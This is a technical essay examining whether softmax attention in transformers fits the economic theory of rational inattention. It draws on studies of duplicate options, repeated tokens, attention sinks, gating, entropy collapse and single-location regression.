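This fixes the sign, but KL divergence from equal weights still isn't mutual information. If a head gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to the same three positions in every text, its weights carry no information about the text. A rationally inattentive agent that chose with those fixed probabilities would incur no penalty, but the head's penalty is 0.27 nats every time.

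In general, the average KL divergence from equal weights is the sum of two parts:

- the mutual information between the situation and the token
- the KL divergence of the average weights from equal weights

In the earlier example with two equally likely situations, the parts are 0.25 and 0.02 nats, which add up to 0.27. The second part is zero only if every token gets the same weight on average. A head with an attention sink is far from meeting that condition, because one position gets much more than an equal share in most texts.

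### Default weights inside the scores

A defender of the rational inattention account can reply that the scores already include the default weights, since a default weight works like a bonus added to the payoff. If a head's score equals vᵢ + λ log P⁰ᵢ, then plain softmax gives the probabilities in Theorem 1 for any default weights. Some attention designs have a separate place for such a term. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) adds a positional bias to each scaled dot product before applying the softmax.

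This reply is correct and removes the objection about attention sinks, but the weights then depend only on the sum of payoff and bias, so many different splits between the two fit equally well. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 could be payoffs with equal default weights. They could also come from default weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with payoffs of 0.31, 0 and 0.10, up to an added constant. With these payoffs, the third token is worth more than the second, although it gets about a third as much attention weight.

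*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) found the same ambiguity in economic data. It extended the theory to agents who make a series of decisions, and showed that an economist who fits an ordinary softmax model to such an agent's choices recovers the payoff plus the logarithm of the default weight. The two models fit the observed choices equally well, but their predictions differ when the problem changes, because a rationally inattentive agent adjusts its default weights.

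The traveller from earlier, with an information cost of 0.5 per nat, takes a fast bus with probability 0.88 when the train is worth 0.4. If the train improves to 0.5, a model with a fixed bias predicts that this probability falls to 0.86. For the rationally inattentive traveller it falls to 0.73, because the default weight of the bus also falls, from 0.69 to 0.50. Steiner and colleagues argue that a standard analysis of a bus company's demand for replacement engines could be wrong for the same reason. A higher engine price makes replacement rarer, so the company also becomes less inclined to check whether an engine needs replacing, and demand falls further than the standard model predicts.

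They add that default weights are easy to recover, because each equals the average frequency of its choice. One could estimate them for a head by averaging its weights for each position over many texts, but this assumes the theory is true. The payoffs this method produces would also pass every optimality condition automatically, for the reason given in the umbrella example.

A better test would retrain the model on a different mix of texts and check whether any default weights a head has change as the theory predicts. Retraining is necessary because these defaults are fixed in the head's matrices after training. The test would be easier with a model that has a learned positional bias, since the bias should match the logarithm of the average weight at each position (in units of the temperature). Even then, the dot products could encode part of the default weights.

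### The missing capacity limit

Sims's agent makes imprecise choices because it learns about the state through a channel with limited capacity. A head has no such channel between its scores and its weights. For 1,000 tokens and a dₖ of 64, it performs 64,000 multiplications to compare one query with all the keys. That number is the same whether the weights are nearly equal or almost entirely concentrated on one token, so flatter weights save no computation. Picking the highest score would, if anything, be simpler than softmax, because it needs no exponentials.

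The scores could instead be noisy signals about an unknown state, which would be how useful each token really is. This seems a more natural description of a trained head, but it doesn't lead to softmax. In the second stage of Matějka and McKay's model, an agent that has received its signal takes the option with the highest expected payoff. The softmax probabilities describe how its choices vary with the true payoffs, and they arise because the signals are noisy. Applying softmax to the signals themselves needs another justification, such as the Bayesian one for single-location regression.

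If the scores are payoffs, there is no information left for the head to acquire. Softmax is the wrong rule for responding to the scores if they are signals instead.

Transformers do have limits elsewhere. A head has to describe each token with a short key vector, and it has to fit everything it collects into one output vector. Designs that score only selected tokens do save computation, but the saving depends on how many tokens they skip and not on the entropy of the weights. None of these limits implies a price of √dₖ per nat. Quadrupling dₖ gives a head more room to describe each token, yet doubles the supposed price of information. (The typical spread of the scores doubles as well, which is why the designers chose this scaling.)

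### Paying for control

In an older economic theory that fits a head better, the agent knows the payoffs but has trouble carrying out its choice. Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, studied games in which players can change their error probabilities at a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derived softmax and some related formulas from a model of a decision-maker who must make an effort to avoid mistakes.

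In its simplest form, the agent maximises

Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − τD(w‖q)

where q gives the probabilities of its actions if it makes no effort. When q is the same for every option, this is exactly the head's problem. The payoffs are visible, the default weights are fixed, and the penalty is KL divergence from equal weights, so the control account matches the head on the state, the default weights and the penalty, where rational inattention doesn't. It doesn't remove the difference in the last row of the table, because its agent still takes one option while a head returns a blend.

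Steiner and colleagues proved that a rational inattention problem is equivalent to a control problem in which the agent sees the state, plus a step in which it chooses the best q. A head with equal default weights leaves out that step. Engh concedes that it looks economically nonsensical to ask for the best choice probabilities when the default weights are not optimal. The question makes sense for a control problem because the agent doesn't choose q, which describes what happens without effort.

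The control account also gives a more sensible value for the head's problem. Nguyen and Zhu's formula gives 1,000 tokens with scores of 0 a value of 55.3 at a temperature of 8, although no token contributes anything. If the cost is KL divergence, the value is 0 however many of these tokens there are. Mattsson and Weibull note that their approach, unlike the usual random utility approach, normalises for the number of alternatives.

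The weaker account gives up limited information, which was the reason for comparing attention with rational inattention. It also needs something in the head to correspond to effort. A head doesn't make slips, since it computes the same weights every time from the same vectors. Sharper weights require larger differences between scores, and so usually queries or keys with larger norms, but larger norms don't require more computation. Anything corresponding to effort would have to come from training, for example from a penalty on matrices with large entries.

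### Red buses and blue buses

The two theories make different predictions about duplicates, which are options known in advance to have the same payoff in every state. The standard example is the red-bus blue-bus problem, which illustrates the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 criticism of Luce's axiom. A traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. If the odds between any two options stay the same, as Luce's axiom requires, and the two buses are equally likely, each option now has probability one third, so the traveller takes the train less often. It would be more reasonable to keep the train at one half and give each bus a quarter.

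Matějka and McKay's Proposition 4 shows that a rationally inattentive agent keeps the probability of choosing the train at one half. More generally, adding a duplicate of an option leaves the probability of every other option unchanged in every state. The original and its duplicate can split the original's previous probability in any proportion.

The proof uses the earlier formula for the best default weights, which multiplies each option's exponentiated payoff by its default weight. Two duplicates have the same exponentiated payoff in every state, so only the sum of their default weights matters. The agent therefore faces the original problem, with that sum in place of the original option's default weight.

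Copying the middle token in the three-token example makes the scaled scores 2, 1, 1 and 0, which raises the sum of their exponentials from 11.107 to 13.825.

| | Top token | Middle token and any copy | Bottom token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| After copying, softmax | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |
| After copying, rationally inattentive agent | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

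The control account with equal default weights for all four tokens agrees with softmax, because it counts the copy as a separate way of making a mistake. A softmax head could match the rationally inattentive agent only if the scaled score of each copy fell by log 2, or 0.69, and by log N with N copies. A head can't make this adjustment if the vectors are fixed, since each score depends only on the query and one key. But earlier layers could detect repetition and change the keys.

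#### Known copies and accidental ties

The test depends on the agent knowing about the duplicates in advance. If it instead faces four exchangeable options and two of them happen to be worth the same today, the default weights are a quarter each, and the agent gives the tied pair 0.393, as softmax does. Matějka and McKay compare two decision problems, one before and one after the agent learns that there is a duplicate option. For a head, however, a text with a repeated word could be just one of many states it encounters.

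A defender of the theory can therefore treat repeated tokens as accidental ties. This saves the theory, but it means even two visibly identical tokens count as unrelated until the head has processed them. The theory then makes the same prediction as softmax, so experiments with repeated tokens no longer test it.

Many options are similar without being duplicates. Matějka and McKay consider a red bus and a blue bus, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and a train that is always worth 0.5. Solving their model with an information cost of 0.4 per nat gives the buses a combined default weight of 0.50 if their speeds are always equal and about 0.85 if their speeds are independent. If the correlation between their speeds is below about −0.31, the agent never takes the train. The combined weight therefore depends on how similar the agent expects the options to be, and it stays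 at its original level only if they are exact duplicates.

#### When a new option helps an old one

Matějka and McKay also show that a new option can make an existing one more popular. If information costs 0.5 per nat and there is a 25% chance that the bus is fast, the traveller takes a train worth 0.5 without checking the bus. Adding a third option, worth 2 if the bus is slow and −2 if it is fast, raises the stakes, so the traveller learns about the bus's speed and takes the bus about 99% of the time when it is fast.

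Softmax with fixed scores can't produce this pattern, because adding a token always lowers the weights of all the others. A transformer could show something similar only by changing the scores, again through its earlier layers. Testing for this pattern would avoid having to decide what counts as a duplicate, but it would require a way to set the payoff from attending to each token.

### Repeated words in trained models

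Repetition is easier to study. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, had language models predict the next word after prompts that repeat a noun up to 30 times and then begin a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Eleven of the 13 models were causal, meaning they predict a token from the text before it. The other two were masked models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides.

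Repeating a noun raised its predicted probability at first and then lowered it. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average probability peaked at 0.223 with three copies and fell to 0.065 with 30. All 13 models showed some decline on average when Wang measured each word from its own peak. When the prediction came directly after the repeated block instead of in a new sentence, the probability rose and then levelled off in the three models tested.

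Wang also measured attention from the prediction slot to the block in four of the models, using ten nouns and averaging over the heads in the last layer. Attention to each copy fell as copies were added, but total attention to the block grew in the three causal models. In the masked model, ModernBERT-large, the total rose from 0.089 with three copies to 0.157 with 20, then fell to 0.143.

We can compare these totals with two simple predictions. If the model treated the copies as duplicates, the total would stay at its three-copy level. If all the scores stayed fixed, the odds of the block against the rest of the text would rise in proportion to the number of copies. (Wang's totals match N − 1 times the attention per copy, so they appear to leave one copy out. The last column therefore assumes an increase from 2 copies to 29.)

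| Model | Total, 3 copies | Total, 30 copies | 30 copies, if scores stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (causal) | 0.109 | 0.471 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (causal) | 0.061 | 0.292 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B (causal) | 0.030 | 0.242 | 0.31 |
| ModernBERT-large (masked) | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.59 |

All four models fall between the two predictions. The causal models are more than halfway towards the fixed-score figure, while the masked model stays close to its original total.

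The data can't show that the masked model is more rationally inattentive. The fixed-score column is an upper limit, because it applies the calculation to an average over heads. If a few heads already give the block nearly all their weight and the others give it almost none, extra copies can't raise the average much, even with fixed scores. The comparison also includes only one masked model. Wang describes the attention results as correlational and leaves the mechanism open.

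#### Why the copies aren't duplicates

Copies of a word have different positions, which can change their scores. In a causal model, each copy can attend to the copies before it but not to those after it, so their vectors differ after the first layer. The number of copies may also help predict what comes next. Someone who has written "river" 30 times is probably doing something different from someone who has written it once, so the benefit of attending to the copies may change as their number grows.

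A rationally inattentive agent could therefore increase its total attention to a block of similar but distinct tokens, as it does with independent buses. Wang's results count against the narrower claim that causal models learn to cancel the effect of repetition by lowering each copy's score by log N, since on average they don't do this in the last layer. A breakdown by layer, using 50 nouns, showed the same pattern at most depths of the causal models, with attention per copy falling more slowly than 1/N.

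*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found a mechanism that works in the opposite direction from the one a rationally inattentive agent would need. The paper investigated why models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer marks the first token of a text, and certain neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector. Later layers then give that token a lot of attention.

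A long run of identical tokens triggers the same neurons because attention computes an average. As the run grows, the text before it receives a vanishing share of the weight, and an average of identical value vectors is that same vector. Yona and colleagues proved that the last copy's vector converges to the one the token would have if it stood alone, so the first layer produces nearly the same output for late copies as for a first token. In the middle layers, repeated copies of "the" drew about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. Switching off these neurons sharply reduced the size of the copies' vectors.

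In this case, repetition makes the copies more prominent, whereas a rationally inattentive agent would give each one less weight. But Yona and colleagues used hundreds of repetitions, far more than ordinary text contains, so the result is better evidence of a fault in the model than of how it normally handles a repeated word.

#### Copying everything

Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, consider a different kind of repetition, in which every token is copied along with its score and value vector. Softmax then gives each copy half the original token's weight, and the head's output doesn't change. Copying all three tokens in the example leaves the total weights at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A rationally inattentive agent that knew about the copies would keep the same totals, so this kind of repetition can't distinguish the agent from softmax, although copying a single token can.

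Yu and Ha regard the invariance as a defect, because the output no longer shows how much evidence there was. They replace the sum in softmax's denominator with one that grows more slowly when tokens are repeated. In the version they used most, copying every token once makes the output about 6.5% larger. They tested the change on networks that predict future links in a changing graph, such as who will interact with whom. The number of past interactions is informative in this task, and accuracy improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set. In a separate test on retrieved text passages, the output carried more information about whether the evidence was complete, but the predictions didn't improve.

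These results suggest that ignoring copies can be a mistake when making predictions, although it is sensible when choosing between two identical buses. Three independent reports that agree are stronger evidence than one. A language model whose total attention grows with repetition may therefore be using information that counts as worthless under the duplicates test.

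## Does training produce the weights the theory calls optimal?

Softmax makes a head's attention weights the best trade-off between score and entropy even before training, and even if the scores are unrelated to how useful the tokens are. Heads therefore behave *as if* they were rationally inattentive only if training gives higher scores to more useful tokens and concentrates attention to the degree that a penalty of √dₖ per nat would justify. Experiments partly support the first condition but mostly count against the second.

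### Where the temperature comes from

Vaswani and colleagues divided scores by √dₖ because of a variance calculation that doesn't involve a limit on capacity. The calculation also assumes that the entries of queries and keys are independent, which is more plausible for random starting matrices than for trained ones.

Training can undo the designers' choice of temperature. If they doubled the temperature of a standard head, training could double every entry of W_q and arrive at the same attention weights. The temperature affects where training starts and how fast it moves, but not which attention weights the head can reach. A penalty on information wouldn't restrain an agent much if the agent could cancel it by rescaling its own payoffs.

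*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) proves a lower bound on the entropy of attention weights. The bound falls exponentially as the spectral norm of the scores (a measure of how much a matrix can stretch a vector) grows. Larger scores can therefore take the entropy close to zero while √dₖ stays the same.

The effect of a fixed temperature also depends on text length. A token whose scaled score is 4.6 above those of 100 others gets half the attention weight. With the same lead over 10,000 others, it gets 1%, and it would need a lead of 9.2 to get half. In a simplified model of attention, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the right multiplier for the scores grows with the logarithm of the text length. With a smaller multiplier, all the token vectors collapse towards one direction, and with a larger one, information stops passing between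 tokens. If the temperature were a price of information, it would have to fall as texts got longer, and the rational inattention account doesn't explain why it should.

### Entropy collapse

Training sometimes concentrates the attention weights so much that their entropy becomes very low. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) calls this entropy collapse and reports that, across several architectures and tasks, it occurred together with unstable training, in which the loss oscillates or diverges. The paper also tested a remedy that controls the spectral norm of the weight matrices and adds a learned scale, which prevented the collapse and made training more stable. But the remedy applies to every linear layer, not only those that produce the queries and keys, so the result doesn't isolate low entropy as the cause of the instability.

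Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, trace the problem to how strongly softmax responds to the variance of the scores. In the three-token example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83 nats, and multiplying the scores by four lowers it to 0.09. They found that attention methods that control the variance, or don't respond to it, prevented the collapse and made training more stable, both in large language models and in a small transformer made only of attention layers.

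They also found that concentrated attention can lead to exploding gradients by increasing the norm of the attention-weight matrix. If 1,000 queries spread their weight equally over 1,000 tokens, the norm is 1. If they all put their full weight on the same token, the norm is about 32, and that token's value vector receives the learning signals of all 1,000 queries at full strength.

The weights remain optimal for the current scores even during a collapse, so we can't use the optimality theorem to tell whether a model is learning well.

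### Concentration that the task doesn't require

Some tasks depend on one token, so low entropy isn't a fault in itself. A better test of the theory is a task where concentrating attention brings no benefit. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) designed one in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*. They divided a vocabulary into equal groups with no tokens in common and built each input from tokens of a single group, which the model has to name. Every token identifies the group, so any attention weights can solve the task.

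An agent would gain nothing from telling the tokens apart in this task, so the entropy-regularised problem would give them equal weights if the scores measured usefulness. Varre and colleagues expected softmax to concentrate on a few tokens instead. To test this, they tried to reverse the model's answer by changing one input token. This was easy with one layer and one head, but it became harder as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

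Their theory explains why this happens. It strips a head down to a set of value vectors and a set of scores, both of which training can change freely. Let wᵢ be token i's attention weight and uᵢ the extent to which its value vector points towards the right answer. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no classification, training changes them at rates proportional to

- wᵢ(uᵢ − ū) for the score, where ū is the average of u weighted by attention
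- wᵢ for uᵢ itself.

The score follows the rule Litman derived, with u as the utility. The rule for u adds a feedback loop. Suppose two tokens start with equal weights and utilities of 1.1 and 0.9. Training raises the first token's score and lowers the second's. The first token then has more weight, so its value vector improves faster. This widens the gap in utility and pushes the scores further apart.

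Varre and colleagues proved that the token with the highest initial utility ends up with all the weight, however small its lead. The loss goes to zero, but it could also have done so with equal weights. Throughout training, the scores rank the tokens in the same order as their utilities, which supports the claim that training gives higher scores to more useful tokens. But much of the difference in utility comes from training itself, and the weights don't settle at a compromise between utility and entropy.

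How far the weights concentrate depends on the loss. With squared error, the gradient usually fades before they concentrate fully. The effect is also weaker when the target is a probability distribution than in classification. Language modeling may be closer to the distribution case, because text often has several plausible next tokens. The proofs also assume a single fixed target and leave out queries and keys. The analysis requires the gradient to line up with the target, which Varre and colleagues acknowledge need not happen in a real network.

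Still, the difference between softmax and its alternatives appears in large models. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with the same computing budget and settings. One used softmax attention and the other used sigmoid attention, which sets each token's weight separately. On random samples of text, the softmax heads gave a much larger share of their weight to the top token. In the simplified model, too, the concentration disappears with sigmoid weights, because raising one token's weight no longer lowers the weights of the others.

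### Why heads attend to the first token

In large models, much of the concentration is on attention sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

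The first token is often a special marker that opens every text and carries no information about it. But when Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a marker fixed in the first position, the sink still formed on whatever token came first.

#### Doing nothing

The leading explanation is that a sink lets a head add almost nothing to the running total when it has nothing useful to contribute. The head does this by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

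Barbero and colleagues found that a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker had the shortest value vector of the tokens they plotted, and the apostrophe had the longest.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove how much weight the sink must take under certain conditions. Suppose the sink's value vector has length at most c₀, and every other value vector extends at least c₁ in some shared direction. If the head's output has length at most δ, the sink's weight must be at least

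(c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

With c₁ = 1 and both c₀ and δ equal to 0.05, that is 0.90. The condition about a shared direction is important because, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out, several value vectors could also cancel one another, giving a negligible output without a sink.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a task where a sink is unavoidable. Each text contains one trigger token, where the model must output the average of the tokens after the opening marker, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. A head could output zero without a sink if the other tokens had value vectors close to zero, but then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. Ran-Milo proved that any single-layer softmax model with a small enough error must put almost all its weight on the opening marker at every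 position except the trigger. With more layers, at least one layer must do so at some position.

ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add to 1, solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. Ran-Milo concludes that normalisation, rather than the way training proceeds, is the fundamental cause of sinks. This seems too strong as a general claim. The theorem covers tasks that require a head to output nothing. No head needs to do that in the task of Varre and colleagues, yet the weights still concentrate. Both results do depend on weights that add to 1, and sinks in language models may well have both causes.

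#### Limiting the mixing

Barbero and colleagues add a reason why a large model would benefit from so many idle heads. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and too much averaging makes their vectors alike. Heads that attend to a sink slow this down. The researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B (for example "greatest" to "best"), and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they had also removed the opening marker.

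This explanation predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although the models reached similar losses.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They trained a small model with the marker always in first place. When they removed the marker, the model's sinks disappeared and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The model had not been trained on text without the marker, so extra mixing may not be the only cause of the higher loss.

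#### How the sink gets its high score

A sink's high score depends little on the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a process similar to the one Yona and colleagues found in LLaMA-2, where an early layer adds very large numbers to the vectors of certain tokens. Normalisation then makes these vectors nearly identical, so the sink's key is almost the same in every prompt. Heads whose queries point towards that key attend to the sink.

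*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the first token's key as a bias. The token's key and value vectors are both unusually short, and it gets high scores because the angle between its key and the queries is small. This contradicts Litman and Guo's explanation, in which the sink has an unusually long key.

A defender of the rational inattention account could argue that a sink's high score measures the benefit of leaving the running total alone. This is quite convincing for the apostrophe head, since the sink gets the weight exactly when the head has nothing to add. But the weight then shows that there was nothing worth retrieving, not that the head used processing capacity to get information about the first token.

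### Gates and null options

If heads use sinks to do nothing, the sinks should shrink when heads have another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this in models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Their gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. When these numbers are near 0, so is the head's gated output, whatever its attention weights are.

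The table shows the average weight on the first token and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

| Gate | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number for a head's whole output | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the output, the same for every text | 36.4% | 5.917 |
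| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |

The gate that can't fall below 0.5 is the most informative comparison. It has the same position as the best gate and also improves predictions, but it can't switch a head off, and the sink hardly shrinks when it is used. This is strong evidence that sinks serve to switch heads off. It doesn't rule out the explanation based on mixing, because a head that is switched off doesn't mix anything either.

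The gate on the value vectors cut the largest numbers in the token vectors from about 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention weight. Qiu and colleagues conclude from this that attention sinks don't depend on very large numbers. They also say the gate didn't reduce attention to the first token, although it fell by more than a third in their own figures.

Gates helped most on texts longer than those in training. At 32,000 tokens, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same on a test of long-text abilities. After the researchers extended the models' context window to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7.

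The imaginary token described earlier, whose value vector is zero, is a null option inside softmax. Luo and colleagues give it a fixed score of 0. Suppose three tokens all have scaled scores of −3. Ordinary softmax gives them a third each, as it would if the scores were all 0 or all 10. With the null option, each gets 0.043 and the other 0.87 goes to the null option, which adds nothing to the output. The weights now depend on the level of the scores as well as their differences, so a head can give every token little weight when none is useful, which in economic terms means the agent can refuse all the options.

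The null option doesn't always replace the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which each head had a learned score for an imaginary token. This token absorbed a lot of weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the option out of their final design, partly because it made the model more complex. The results may be mixed because the first token already works as a sink, so moving the weight would do little to reduce the training loss.

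### Sinks and the bounded-rationality measure

Sinks are a serious problem for Nguyen and Zhu's bounded-rationality measure, which equals minus the temperature times the logarithm of the largest attention weight. The measure gives the same value to a head that puts 0.99 of its weight on an uninformative first token and a head that puts 0.99 on the one relevant word in the text. At a temperature of 8, that value is −8 × log 0.99, or 0.08, which is close to what Nguyen and Zhu call full rationality.

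At this temperature, any head that puts at least 0.8 of its weight on one token has a value below 1.8. If most heads in a large model are like those Barbero and colleagues counted, a low average over heads mainly shows that many heads are idle.

The measure could also rate a worse model as more rational than a better one. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token received 83% of the weight on average, and gating reduced this to 4%. Unless other tokens became equally dominant, the measure would have risen in that layer, making the gated model look less rational even though it predicts text better. One could leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights, but sinks can also form at other tokens, and the rescaled weights of an idle head may not mean anything.

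### Single-location regression

The best evidence that training can find the right scores comes from single-location regression, the artificial task mentioned earlier. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. The input is a sequence of random vectors, and the answer depends only on the relevant token, whose position varies.

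Two hidden directions define the task. The relevant token is shifted along the first direction, so a model can find it. The answer is how far that token extends along the second direction, sometimes with added noise. A model has to learn both directions from examples, and they correspond to a head's key and value matrices. Marion and colleagues motivate the task with sentiment analysis, where changing a single word can turn a positive sentence negative.

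#### Linear models

An ordinary linear model gives each position a fixed coefficient, so it can't adjust when the relevant token's position changes. In one of Marion and colleagues' settings, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 0.5. With ten equally likely positions, the best linear model has an error of 0.474 by their formula. This advantage shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer.

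Their attention-based model, in contrast, approaches the lowest possible error as the vectors get longer, provided the number of tokens grows more slowly. To make the proof manageable, Marion and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that sets each token's weight separately and can make it negative. The result therefore supports the idea of selecting tokens by their content, but not the softmax formula.

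#### How close softmax comes to the best estimator

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, mentioned earlier, supplies the missing optimality proof for softmax. If the odds that token i rather than token j is the relevant one are exp(c(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where rᵢ is token i's component along the first hidden direction, then a softmax head can match the best possible estimator exactly. To do so, its value vector must match the second hidden direction, and its key must be c times the first.

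That paper compares against linear attention, which still uses each token's content but gives the token a weight of 1 plus its score. With two tokens, the paper's formulas give the following average squared errors, where always answering zero has an error of 1.

| Shift of the relevant token | Linear attention | Softmax, equal to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.154 | 0.026 |
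| 5 standard deviations | 0.069 | 0.0003 |

In a variant of the task where the relevant token is always the one with the highest reading, softmax attention can reach zero error at any sequence length, but linear attention does no better than always answering zero once the sequence is long enough.

The paper also reports results for two other formulas, both between those of linear attention and softmax. One set each weight separately and did worse when sequences varied in length. The other made the weights add to 1 but used a function that grows more slowly than the exponential, and fell further behind as sequences got longer. On this task, then, both the exponential and the normalisation contribute to the result.

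#### Whether training finds the solution

In *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers*, Dohmatob (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of softmax attention on this task and proved that gradient descent converges to the ideal parameters under broad conditions. Marion and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for their modified attention when training begins from starting points that meet some conditions on the hidden directions.

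Both results assume unlimited data. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* finds that softmax no longer matches the best estimator when the number of examples is limited. Softmax still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting tested, and its gap to the best estimator closed as the data grew. The paper derives these results with a standard but non-rigorous method from physics, though simulated training from random starting points agreed with them very well.

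Training can take a long time to reach the optimal weights. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a simpler version of the problem in which the relevant token is always the last. Attention starts to sharpen only after the model has learned to read the answer from an average of all the tokens. In their theory, the initial plateau in the loss grows in proportion to the number of tokens, apart from a logarithmic factor. Standard two-layer transformers also showed a plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

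#### What the temperature means in this task

Single-location regression is the clearest case of training producing both the right scores and the right concentration. But it supports the Bayesian reading of softmax more than the economic one, because the weights are spread out by uncertainty about which token is relevant, and no term in the loss penalises information. Training has to set the effective temperature by adjusting the key's norm, since the key's dimension doesn't determine it.

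The weights should add to 1 because the task also guarantees that exactly one token is relevant. Suppose instead that half of all sequences contain no relevant token, and that the right answer for those sequences is zero. With readings of 2, 1 and 0 and a shift of 1 standard deviation, Bayes' rule then adds about 4.95 to softmax's denominator. The weights fall from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.460, 0.169 and 0.062, and the remaining 0.308 is the probability that no token is relevant.

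This is a null option that follows from the task instead of being added by a designer. The extra term is proportional to the number of tokens, so a learned constant would be exactly right for only one sequence length. Ordinary softmax can't represent the possibility that nothing is relevant unless a token with a zero value vector can receive the weight.

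## Do language models choose as rational inattention predicts?

Economists can't look inside the people they study, so they test rational inattention using only data on choices. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, treating the whole model as the agent and its answers as the choices. The tests don't use attention weights. Economists use "attention" here to mean the information an agent acquires.

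### Choices in known states

The tests need a task in which the experimenter knows the state and the agent has to find out what it is. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and chosen perfectly. People often didn't, which suggests that they didn't find counting worth the effort.

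In one of these experiments, either 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red, with equal probability. A correct guess earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, depending on the round, and each point was a 1% chance of a cash prize. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, give the combined results. When a correct guess earned 5 points, the shares of all trials were:

| | 49 balls are red | 51 balls are red |
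|---|---|---|
| Guess "49" | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Guess "51" | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Let Pᵢ(a, ω) be these shares and uᵢ(a, ω) the payoff, where i is the decision problem (here, the reward on offer), a is the action and ω is the state.

### Caplin and Dean's two conditions

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that data of this kind fit some version of rational inattention if and only if they satisfy two conditions, one on how the agent uses its information and one on which information it acquires.

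**No improving action switches (NIAS).** For every action a that the agent takes, and every alternative b,

Σ_ω Pᵢ(a, ω) uᵢ(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω Pᵢ(a, ω) uᵢ(b, ω)

An agent passes this test if it couldn't do better by replacing one of its actions with another every time. The guesses in the table pass. The "49" guesses earned 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 points per trial, and changing them all to "51" would have earned 0.20 × 5 = 1.00. The "51" guesses earned 1.50, and changing them all to "49" would have earned 0.65.

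The same guesses would fail if a correct "51" earned 10 points instead of 5. Changing every "49" to "51" would then earn 0.20 × 10 = 2.00, which is more than 1.85.

**No improving attention cycles (NIAC).** Let G(i, j) be the most the agent could earn in problem j with the information it acquired in problem i. For any sequence of problems 1, 2, …, J,

Σⱼ G(j, j) ≥ Σⱼ G(j+1, j)

where problem J+1 means problem 1. In words, the agent couldn't raise its total earnings by swapping information between problems. People guessed correctly 67% of the time for 5 points and 71% of the time for 40, which gives these values of G:

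| Information acquired for | Earnings when a correct guess pays 5 | Earnings when a correct guess pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The 5-point problem | 3.35 | 26.80 |
| The 40-point problem | 3.55 | 28.40 |

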